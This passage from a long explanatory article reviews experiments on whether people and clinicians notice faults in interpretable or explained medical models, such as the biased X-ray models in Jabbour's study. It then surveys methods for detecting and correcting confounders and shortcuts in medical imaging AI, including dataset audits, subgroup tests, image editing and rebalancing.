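weight of advice = size of the change in the estimate ÷ distance from the first estimate to the model's prediction

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,500,000 and settles on $1,150,000 has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. People's weights of advice were similar for the clear two-input model and the eight-input black box, and people with clear models were no longer worse at correcting predictions for unusual flats. Committing to a price before seeing the prediction may have made them look at each flat more carefully.

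The fourth experiment tested the overload explanation more directly. The researchers gave 800 people the two-input model, either clear or as a black box, and no longer asked them to guess its prediction. Half of the participants saw a message in red, shown only for the odd flats, that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. The experiment also included a second invented flat, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet, for which the formula gives a price of $1,140,000.

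The table shows how much less the clear-model groups corrected the model than the black-box groups did. The gaps are in standard deviations, calculated from the paper's test statistics and group sizes.

| Experiment | Flat of 726 square feet | Flat of 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| 1: New York prices | 0.19 | not used |
| 2: prices divided by ten | 0.34 | not used |
| 3: own estimate first | 0.01 (not significant) | not used |
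| 4: no message | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 4: message about the layout | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.16 (not significant) |

When no message pointed out the odd layout, the clear model again made people worse at correcting the price, even though there was no earlier guess on the screen to anchor them. With the message, this disadvantage disappeared for one flat and shrank for the other. The result fits the explanation that people missed the layout because the clear model overloaded them with information. It doesn't prove that explanation, because the message would help people who had missed the layout for any reason.

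Another result points to overload. In the first two experiments, the group with the clear eight-input model was the worst at guessing the model's predictions, strayed furthest from the model's good predictions and made the largest errors in estimating prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed this only afterwards and had not preregistered it. If it holds for clinicians, large additive models could overload them even more, since the pneumonia model had 46 curves and ten grids, compared with eight weights here.

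The researchers propose that software should warn users about unusual cases, ask for their own estimate first and hide the model's workings until they ask to see them. The warning would often miss errors caused by confounders. A program can flag a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms because both numbers are on record. The haze model is badly wrong about patients who walked to the fixed machine and have a hazy film. But haze is its only input and half of all films are hazy, so a program could not flag these patients as unusual unless someone had also recorded the machine.

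It is unclear how far these results apply to clinicians. They know more about their patients than most people know about Manhattan flats, and a mistake matters more to them, but they have less time and many more facts to consider. The paper says that experts, or people working in medicine, might behave differently.

Transparency helped the researchers design the experiment. To invent a flat that the model would misprice, they looked at the model's weights and saw that it put far too much value on extra bathrooms. They say this would have been harder with a black box. They were looking for a fault rather than trying to price a flat, much as other researchers were checking a model when they found the asthma rule, before anyone used it on patients.

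Professional training doesn't guarantee that people will notice a model's errors either. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted common faults in a dataset and watched 11 data scientists explore a model of the data with GAM plots or SHAP. They also surveyed 197 others. They concluded that data scientists trust such tools too much and misuse them, and that few could accurately describe what the plots showed. Caruana, a leading advocate of GAMs, co-wrote the paper.

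### Clinicians with a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) published the most relevant experiment on clinicians in *JAMA*. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each reviewed descriptions, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly can't keep up with the body's needs. For each patient, the clinician assessed separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were causes. Accuracy was the share of these assessments that were correct.

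The Hospitalist describes the order in which clinicians saw nine patients. The first two came without a model's predictions, the next six came with them, and the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. For three of the six, the predictions came from a standard model, and for the other three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. They did not tell clinicians whether the model was standard or biased.

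According to the trial's registration, which Syfrah reproduces, each clinician encountered one of three biases. One model always rated heart failure as likely in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more. Another always rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over. The third always rated COPD as likely when the X-ray had been through a particular processing filter, which is an acquisition artefact. Each model gave the standard predictions for the other two diagnoses.

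The percentages in the table come from adding the reported changes to the clinicians' accuracy without a model.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | not applicable |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, roughly four times as much as the standard model had raised it without heat maps. These figures are averages across all three diagnoses, but the model was biased on only one. If the whole loss came from that diagnosis, accuracy on it fell by about 34 points.

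Heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). This range includes slight harm, no effect, and recovery of more than half of the loss. Even at the upper end, clinicians would do worse than they did with no model.

The researchers made the heat maps post-hoc with Grad-CAM, one of the gradient methods that did poorly on planted artefacts, and showed them only when the model's score for a diagnosis exceeded 50 out of 100. A defender of interpretable models could blame the method for some of the clinicians' errors, but not all, because in at least some cases the maps did reveal the problem. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows the X-ray of a patient without pneumonia, with bones highlighted instead of the lungs. The researchers had trained this model to predict age, which shows in bone density, but they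 presented it to clinicians as a model for pneumonia, and some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

Here the explanation looked implausible, but that was not enough to alert the doctor. This counts against the hope that a faithful explanation of a shortcut will give the shortcut away. Jabbour says in the University of Michigan article that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A radiologist may see at once that bones are poor evidence of pneumonia, but a hospital physician who has never used a heat map may assume that a coloured area means the computer has found something.

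Of the three biases, the processing filter is the most like the scanner traces found in image collections, and it is probably harder to spot in a heat map if it altered the whole film. The main results combine all three biases, so they don't show whether clinicians handled the filter less well than age or weight.

A clinician using an inherently interpretable image model would face much the same task. If a part-prototype model displayed a patch of collarbone as evidence of pneumonia, the clinician would still have to notice the mistake and overrule the prediction. A point score with the line "aged 80 or over: 3 points" would show its reliance on age more plainly, but clinicians might find that line reasonable because pneumonia is common in old age. Jabbour and colleagues tested neither kind of model.

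Heat maps seem to add little to clinicians' accuracy even when the model is sound. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

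The same review rates only eight studies as having a low risk of bias, and some of those measured opinions more than decisions. In one, 97 clinicians gave Grad-CAM high ratings for understandability and trust. In another, 118 non-experts preferred counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Such ratings are weak evidence of whether anyone would catch a confounder, because a clinician can find an explanation clear and trustworthy even when the model is wrong.

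### An interpretable model for diabetic eye disease

In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a model designed to detect early diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They tested it with ophthalmologists in a reader study, an experiment in which doctors assess the same kind of images with and without help. Mild retinopathy usually causes no symptoms, and the signs in a photograph can be a few tiny spots.

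Like MedicalPatchNet, the model scores small squares of the image and averages the scores. Its squares overlap, and each measures 33 by 33 pixels in a photograph of 512 by 512. During training, the model minimises

prediction error + λ × (sum of the sizes of all the squares' scores)

The second term pushes most scores towards zero, so only a few squares stand out. A doctor then sees up to twelve boxes around the squares with the strongest evidence.

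The model had an AUC of 0.904 on held-out photographs, and a black-box network had 0.935. Three ophthalmologists had marked the signs of disease on 65 photographs. About 95% of the model's boxes contained at least one of their marks, compared with 66% of the boxes drawn from a post-hoc method on the black-box network.

In the reader study, six ophthalmologists judged 60 photographs with no help, 60 with the model's prediction and its confidence, and 60 with the boxes as well. Each set had 20 healthy eyes, 20 with mild disease and 20 with moderate disease. The researchers selected the photographs so that the model was right on exactly 15 of each 20.

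| Measure | No help | Prediction | Prediction and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all photographs | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Correct, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Correct, mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Seconds per photograph | 15.2 | 15.9 | 11.7 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the prediction. Adding the boxes raised accuracy by a further 2.8 points overall, which could be due to chance. The boxes seem to have helped more with mild disease, where accuracy rose from 61.7% to 73.3%, but that difference was not statistically significant either. The saving in time was clearer, with doctors taking about a quarter less time with the boxes than with the prediction alone, presumably because they knew where to look.

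The photographs were unusually hard. Calling every eye diseased would have been right 67% of the time, and the doctors did worse than that without help. When they saw the model's prediction, they were right about as often as the model, which was right on 75% of the photographs by design. Three of the six doctors were also authors of the paper, and those three had marked the signs of disease. The paper does not mention randomising the order of the three tasks, so practice may explain some of the time saved.

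Djoumessi and colleagues also looked separately at the photographs the model got wrong and found no significant effect on the doctors' accuracy. They concluded that the model's errors did not harm the doctors' decisions, unlike in some earlier studies. If that is right, it is an important advantage over the heat maps in Jabbour's experiment.

The evidence for it is limited, however, because the model was wrong on only 15 photographs per task, which gives 90 readings from six doctors. With so few readings, accuracy could have fallen by ten percentage points without producing a significant result, and the researchers did not formally calculate how many they needed.

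The model's mistakes also differed in kind from those a confounder causes. *An Inherently Interpretable AI model improves Screening Speed and Accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2024 preprint) reports that doctors were less accurate on these photographs in all three tasks, including the one without the model. So the model tended to fail on eyes that people also found difficult. Two clinicians examined 30 healthy eyes that the model had confidently called diseased, and found that the model's boxes typically contained real abnormalities that were too few or too slight for a diagnosis. A model that relied on traces left by a camera could fail on eyes that any ophthalmologist would judge correctly, and its boxes could contain nothing abnormal. Doctors might find those errors easier to catch, or they might keep searching a box until they found something that seemed abnormal.

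Even when the model was wrong, doctors decided faster with the boxes than with the prediction alone. The researchers describe this as slightly positive, but deciding faster also gave doctors less time to find the mistake.

### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have given clinicians an inherently interpretable model, whether prototype, concept or additive, that relied on an artefact and recorded whether they noticed. The experiments on pricing flats used a readable model with a known fault, but the participants were lay people. Jabbour's study gave clinicians a model with a known bias, but explained its predictions with post-hoc heat maps. The ophthalmologists used an interpretable model with no known shortcut.

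*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes an experiment in a simulated intensive-care unit, where physicians treated six patients with sepsis and received computer recommendations that could be safe or unsafe. Each physician examined a mannequin and the patient's data, then told a nurse how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give. In a pilot test, doctors agreed with 93% of the researchers' ratings of what was safe. Researchers could adapt this design to study confounders by taking the unsafe advice from a readable model with a misleading term.

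*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* tested whether clinicians notice a wrong explanation. For ten cases, the researchers shuffled the list of how much each input had contributed to a recommended insulin dose, and experts checked that the result made no clinical sense. Clinicians chose a dose unaided, then with the recommended dose, and then with the false explanation as well, without being warned. A confounder instead causes a fault in what the model learned. The explanation can describe that model correctly, so the list of contributions might look sensible.

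A useful experiment would probably need both an obvious artefact, such as a ruler, and one hidden behind a believable clinical variable, such as haze. It would also need patients for whom the model's shortcut gives the wrong answer. Otherwise, a clinician who ignored the problem would score as well as one who noticed it.

### Laws that rely on clinicians' review

American law takes into account whether clinicians can check a model. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports medical decisions from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Programs that analyse medical images cannot qualify for the exemption.

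The image models discussed here therefore remain subject to device regulation, no matter how readable their last step is. The exemption matters for point scores and additive models that use hospital records, and the basis for these models' outputs is also the easiest to display.

Clinicians could review the entire basis of such a model and still miss a confounder. If a radiologist entered the haze by hand, the haze model would not analyse images, and any clinician could read its single weight in seconds. But that basis would not include the role of the portable machine.

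Reviewers at least have a chance of catching a fault that is visible, like the one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. The closest evidence on how often they do comes from lay people pricing property, and most of it suggests that showing people the model's weights makes them slightly worse at spotting the fault. Clinicians reviewing a risk score might do much better, but apparently no experiment has tested this.

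According to a 2023 University of Michigan article, guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, called on developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review its reasoning. Jabbour's experiment suggests that this review is not a reliable safeguard for software that reads images. The clinicians could review heat maps showing which parts of an image the biased models used, but their accuracy was still about nine percentage points lower than with no model.

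## Ways to test for confounders without relying on reading the model

Clinicians may miss a confounder even when a model displays it, so developers and regulators also need tests that work when nobody notices anything odd. FDA staff helped develop one that examines the data before anyone trains a model on it.

### Auditing the data

The test is called G-AUDIT, and its developers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA present it in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025). For every attribute on record, such as a patient's age or the year of a photograph, it measures utility for predicting the diagnosis and detectability in the image, the two properties that together make a shortcut possible. The formula for utility is

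utility = uncertainty about the diagnosis − uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known

Uncertainty here means entropy, measured in bits. If a share p of patients have the disease, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 when half of them have it and 0 when all or none do. Of the invented mole photographs, 22% show melanoma, so the uncertainty is 0.76 bits. Knowing whether a ruler is present lowers the average to 0.67 bits, so the ruler has a utility of 0.09 bits. Knowing whether the specialist clinic took the photograph has a higher utility, 0.15 bits. Drenkow and colleagues also rescale these values and adjust them for chance.

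To measure detectability, the researchers split the set of images into parts, train a network on all but one part to predict the attribute, and apply it to the remaining part. They repeat this until every image has a prediction from a network that wasn't trained on it, then calculate how much information the predictions contain about the true attribute.

A network may seem to detect an attribute when it is recognising the disease and guessing the attribute from that. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Data AUDIT*, a forerunner of G-AUDIT. They left a set of skin images unchanged and gave each one a random label for an imaginary artefact, with the label more common among the malignant lesions. Networks predicted the label well above chance, but it no longer seemed detectable once the researchers held the diagnosis constant. For skin images, G-AUDIT therefore trains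 separate networks on malignant and benign lesions.

This correction would be wrong for some data. Suppose injuries and infections are unrelated but both can kill. Among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had an infection, so holding death constant creates a link that doesn't otherwise exist. The researchers must therefore first decide whether the disease produces the inputs, as in a photograph of a mole, or the inputs lead to the outcome, as in a prediction of death.

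Drenkow and colleagues applied the audit to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three most worrying attributes describe the photograph rather than the patient. An image's height and width are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic. Networks could recover the original height and width even though the researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions before the audit. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but had no utility, so it was unlikely to be a shortcut in this collection.

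Because utilities of about 0.05 look negligible, the researchers translate them into AUC. They add a conspicuous mark to the images, link it to malignancy with a chosen utility and train a model. They then test the model on images where the mark appears only on benign lesions. At the utilities of the top three attributes, the AUC was about 0.2 lower than on images with the original pattern. This is an approximate worst case, because it assumes a perfectly detectable attribute and a hospital where the association has reversed.

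Rulers aren't in the table because the audit used the collection's standard records, which don't list them. Pavlak and colleagues could rank rulers in another skin collection, HAM10000, because other researchers had published extra labels that included them. Rulers came third among the causes for concern, after image source and skin colour, and ahead of surgical ink.

In the haze example, the audit would flag the X-ray machine if the hospital had recorded which machine took each image, because the machine predicts the disease and haze reveals the machine even among patients with the same diagnosis. Without that record, the audit could examine only haze, which a radiologist would accept as a sign of disease. Drenkow and colleagues acknowledge that an attribute with high utility and detectability may be a legitimate sign, and that it takes expert knowledge to decide whether it is.

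The audit also considers attributes one at a time, so it can miss attributes that are useful only in combination. Suppose one clinic puts rulers beside suspicious moles and another puts them beside harmless ones. The ruler could have no utility in the pooled photographs, but a network that recognised both the ruler and the clinic could use the two together.

### External validation

Testing a model at a new hospital can help detect a confounder that no one suspected. If the model depends on a local habit, its AUC should fall where the habit is different, as it did for the pneumonia networks in Indiana. But the AUC can fall for other reasons too.

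A model's AUC can fall by the same amount at a second hospital whether a shortcut no longer works there or the diseased patients there have milder disease. In an invented example, a model with no shortcut ranks a patient with severe disease above a healthy patient 95% of the time, and a patient with mild disease above a healthy one 70% of the time. At the developers' hospital, 80% of diseased patients have severe disease, so the AUC is 0.90. At a second hospital, only 20% of diseased patients have severe disease, so the AUC is 0.75.

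The equipment may also be at fault without being a confounder. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025), a paper on ultrasound models, notes that a new scanner may produce poorer images or show the same anatomy differently. Hospitals may label the disease by different standards, as Mount Sinai and the NIH did. To find out which explanation is right, someone has to compare patients, images and records at the two hospitals.

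An AUC that stays high at other hospitals doesn't prove the model is safe either, because the hospitals may share the confounder, as the ruler example showed. If ten hospitals all send their sickest patients to portable machines that add haze, the haze model could pass external tests at all ten. Testing at more hospitals helps only if some of them have different practices.

A model that relies on an artefact can score well even at a hospital where the artefact never occurs. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained networks to find drusen, small deposits under the retina, in cross-sectional eye scans. They imitated an acquisition artefact by filtering certain fine patterns out of some images. In 95% of the training images, the filter was applied if drusen were present and not otherwise. On unfiltered test images, the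 network had an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers instead filtered mostly the healthy eyes in the test images, the AUC fell to 0.74.

In the same study, researchers trained a network to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. The confounder was the patient's sex, and 95% of the training films showed either a man with an effusion or a woman without one. The AUC was 0.79 both on the collection's original test films and on films selected so that sex was unrelated to effusion. It fell to 0.46 on films where most of the men had no effusion and most of the women did.

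Few real hospitals would have data in which an association is so neatly reversed. Müller and Berens built the revealing test set by selecting films, which they could do because the collection records each patient's sex.

### Subgroup and matched testing

Once researchers have recorded a suspected confounder, they can hold it constant. A subgroup test measures the model's performance separately for each value of that variable. The haze model has an AUC of 0.66 overall but 0.5, no better than chance, on each machine. Researchers also used subgroup tests to find confounding in the tumour networks in the Warwick study. A matched test compares diseased patients with healthy patients who have the same recorded characteristics. Researchers used one to find confounding in the hip-fracture detector.

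Both tests come closer to identifying the cause than external validation does, but they need many patients. Suppose a test set has 200 diseased and 3,200 healthy patients, and the model's AUC is 0.80. By a standard approximation, the 95% margin of error is about 0.04 either way. If researchers divide the patients by five yes-or-no characteristics, the 32 resulting groups average about six diseased and 100 healthy patients each. The margin in a group that size is about 0.22, so an observed AUC of 0.80 could come from a nearly useless model or a nearly perfect one.

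Matching makes better use of small numbers of patients because it combines all the characteristics in a single comparison, but researchers have to discard patients who have no match. If every patient with the disease was scanned on one machine and every healthy patient on another, as nearly happened in some COVID-19 datasets, no matches exist.

A subgroup can also have a confounder of its own. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises checking each subset for unexpected differences in other recorded features. If a laboratory used one slide scanner mainly for older patients and another for younger ones, the scanner might cause a model's poor results in older patients. Even patients from a single hospital can differ in this way, as those in Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department did.

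Matching on too many variables can make a sound model look confounded. Doctors may order an urgent hip X-ray because the leg looks deformed, and patients with urgent orders but no fracture may have other injuries that resemble one. Even a detector that relies on the bone's appearance would then do worse on the matched patients, because those with and without fractures are harder to tell apart. The second network in the hip study kept its AUC after a looser match, which is some evidence against this explanation, but most studies don't have a second network for comparison.

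### Editing the image

Researchers can change one thing in a patient's image and measure how the model's output changes, which avoids having to find comparable patients. Pasting a calibration chart into a photograph of a melanoma is easier than changing the anatomy, and researchers know exactly which pixels they changed.

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that uses an image generator to add a disease to a real chest X-ray, based on a short description such as "right upper lobe mass". The researchers took films whose radiology reports noted no abnormality and made six edited versions of each, adding an enlarged heart, oedema, an effusion, pneumonia, a hernia or a lung mass. They gave the original and edited films to four existing models and recorded how the score for every disease changed. If a model's hernia score rises when only oedema has been added, the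 model may be treating any sign of illness as evidence of every disease.

All four models behaved this way to some degree. In the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised the scores for the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentiles. In another, ElixrB, edits raised the scores for pneumonia and oedema by 58 to 75 percentiles. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models probably use other diseases as shortcuts.

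That conclusion depends on whether the edits added only what the researchers requested. Two radiology readers, one of them still in training, examined 400 edited films each. They judged 93% of the films realistic and found the requested disease in 89 to 99% of cases, depending on which of the six diseases it was. But an unrequested enlarged heart appeared in 35 to 50% of the films for most other diseases, and in 92% of those edited to show oedema.

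Suppose the edit for a lung mass also enlarges the heart in 40% of films. A faultless model might raise its score for an enlarged heart by 50 percentiles in those films and not change it in the others. The average score would rise by 20 percentiles, and a researcher could mistake this for evidence of a shortcut. The rising scores for hernia are harder to explain this way, because the common unwanted additions were enlarged hearts and oedema.

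Cooke and colleagues also acknowledge that the edits may change a film in ways people can't see. The generator was trained on X-rays from a single Boston hospital, where some diseases may be more common on portable films. An edit that adds oedema could therefore add traces of the portable machine that the readers couldn't notice. The readers also saw no unedited films for comparison, which may have made their ratings of realism too generous.

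The experiment provides little evidence about acquisition artefacts, because RoentMod added only diseases. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* notes that edited test images work well for local objects such as medical devices but are hard to make for factors such as scanner type, whose traces may be spread over the whole image.

### Looking inside the network

Two methods from December 2025 require no editing. Each examines the model itself by comparing it with a model that predicts the suspected confounder.

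*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* uses the last step of an image network, which is usually a weighted sum of numbers computed from the image. The researchers freeze the network and train a second set of weights to predict the scanner from the same numbers. They then calculate

cosine similarity = sum of (diagnosis weight × scanner weight) ÷ (length of diagnosis weights × length of scanner weights)

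where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If the diagnosis weights are 3 and 1 and the scanner weights are 1 and 3, the similarity is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6, so the two predictions draw on much the same information. A value near 0 suggests that they draw on different information. Before comparing the weights, the researchers re-express them along the directions in which the training images vary most.

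The researchers tried this on a network that identifies the fetal body part in an ultrasound image. The network's numbers predicted the scanner with an AUC of 0.91, but the two sets of weights were barely aligned. The researchers then selected the training images so that most images of each body part came from one scanner. The alignment rose, most strongly in a network trained to predict both the body part and the scanner, although accuracy hardly changed.

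They also examined SA-SonoNet, an existing model that predicts premature birth from images of the cervix. Its weights were only weakly aligned with those for the scanner and moderately aligned with those for the length of the cervix, an established sign of risk. They take this as evidence that the model uses clinical information rather than the scanner. But its weights were also moderately aligned with those for pixel spacing, an imaging setting, so the result doesn't rule out a confounder.

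Comparing weights can neither establish nor rule out that a model's output depends on the scanner, as the invented lesion example shows. The model that subtracts the background to cancel the scanner's offset has weights of 1 and −1, and a scanner predictor that uses only the background has weights of 0 and 1. Their similarity is −0.71, which looks like a shortcut, although the subtraction is harmless. In the version where the scanner is a confounder, the model's weights are 1 and 0, so the similarity is 0, even though the model counts the scanner's offset as evidence of cancer.

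The second method, OSCAR, compares heat maps from three models (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*). One is the model under test, one predicts the suspect attribute, and one, the balanced model, predicts the disease after training on data in which the attribute and the disease are unrelated. OSCAR divides the images into regions and ranks the regions by how strongly each model's heat maps highlight them, taking the median rank over all test images. If the tested model relies on the attribute, its ranking should resemble the attribute model's even after accounting for the balanced model's ranking.

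They measure this with a partial correlation. Write r with two letters for the correlation between two rankings, with T for the tested model, A for the attribute model and B for the balanced one:

partial correlation = (r_TA − r_TB × r_AB) ÷ √((1 − r_TB²) × (1 − r_AB²))

For example, if the correlations were 0.8 between T and A, 0.6 between T and B, and 0.5 between A and B, the result would be 0.72, so most of the resemblance between the tested model and the attribute model would remain.

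The researchers tested OSCAR on effusion and sex in chest X-rays. In all but 50 of the 10,000 training X-rays, women had effusions and men did not. The partial correlation was 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the network and how the researchers divided the images. It fell towards zero as they added more X-rays that broke the pattern.

The experiment also confirmed that finding information in a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. A simple classifier could predict sex from the numbers inside the heavily biased ResNet50 network with an AUC of 0.92, and from those inside the balanced network with an AUC of 0.91, although the balanced network performed much better on the patients who broke the pattern.

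Since OSCAR compares rankings, nobody has to recognise the shortcut in a heat map. But its heat maps came mainly from Grad-CAM, and the regions have to line up across patients. A trace that affected every region equally might not change the ranking. The method also needs the attribute to have been recorded, and enough varied patients to train the balanced model. Achara and colleagues could not fully balance that model for Alzheimer's brain scans because they had too few patients in the rarer groups.

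### Correcting the model during training

Developers who know the confounder can try to stop a model from learning it. Müller and Berens compared several ways of doing so on the retinal scans and chest X-rays described above. The simplest is rebalancing, which repeats training examples with rare combinations of confounder and disease, such as women with effusions, until the confounder no longer predicts the disease in the training data.

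The other methods change what the network learns. Adversarial training adds a second classifier that tries to identify the confounder from the network's internal numbers, and trains the network to make it fail. Disentanglement splits those numbers into one part for the disease and another for the confounder, then minimises

prediction error + λ × statistical dependence between the two parts

Distance correlation and mutual information are two ways to measure that dependence. The table gives the AUC for the disease on the original test images and on images where the training association was reversed.

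| Training method | Chest, original | Chest, reversed | Retina, original | Retina, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

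Rebalancing alone achieved nearly all of the improvement on the chest X-rays. The more complicated methods added at most 0.01, well within the variation between training runs. They seem to have helped more on the retinal scans, although the results for rebalancing varied widely there. Distance correlation by itself barely improved the reversed result for chest X-rays, so a method won't necessarily work on a new task.

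Müller and Berens also checked how much information about the confounder remained in the part of the network meant for the disease. On the chest X-rays, a simple classifier could identify the patient's sex from that part with 85% accuracy after ordinary training and 67% after rebalancing. After either of the two best disentanglement methods, accuracy was 52 to 54%, close to guessing. The rebalanced network still contained information about sex, even though its diagnoses held up almost as well.

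Every method in the comparison except ordinary training needs training images labeled for the confounder. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, tested what happens when such labels are scarce. They compared five correction methods with little data and a very strong confounder, which was also present in the validation images that developers use to choose a model's settings.

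Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which generates altered images that change the model's decision and adds them to the training data to break the false association. It was also the only one of the five that didn't need images labelled by their combination of diagnosis and confounder. Sidney Bender is also first author on the 2023 paper that proposed the method, so a comparison by an independent team would be more convincing.

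For the other four methods, Delzer and Bender tried to obtain the group labels automatically with SpRAy, a program that clusters images by their heat maps, so that images the model classifies for the same reason should end up together. It worked poorly when the features were complex or the rare groups very small. Small groups also made it hard to tune the methods, because a setting could seem best based on only a few validation images. A hospital with a strong confounder is likely to have the same shortage of patients who break the pattern.

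### What a readable model adds once there is a suspect

Most of these tests and remedies require someone to name the confounder, and usually to record it for every patient. External validation doesn't, but a fall in AUC at a new hospital can have several explanations. A readable model doesn't solve either problem, but once someone suspects the X-ray machine, the model can help them find where the machine's influence enters the prediction.

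A hypothetical part-prototype model for lung disease adds up prototype scores to get the log-odds. To test it, researchers select patients without the disease and compare each prototype's average presence on films from two machines.

| Prototype | Weight | Portable | Fixed | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the heart | 2 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Pale area at the base of the lung | 4 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.60 |
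| Crossing ribs | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The average log-odds are 1.70 higher on portable films, and the pale area accounts for nearly all of the gap. With a black box, the researchers could measure the same gap and divide it among the numbers in the network's last layer, but there may be thousands of those, and none has a patch or a name that a radiologist could examine.

The radiologist would still have to find out why the pale area is more common on portable films. The machine may produce it, or the bedridden patients may have fluid in their lungs from another illness. If the machine produces it, the developers can disable that prototype, as Nauta and colleagues did with the calibration charts, and repeat the matched test to see whether the gap closes. The same calculation works for the concepts in a concept bottleneck model or the curves in a GAM. It is less useful when the machine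 raises each of fifty prototypes slightly, because the developers would have to disable much of the model to remove the machine's influence.
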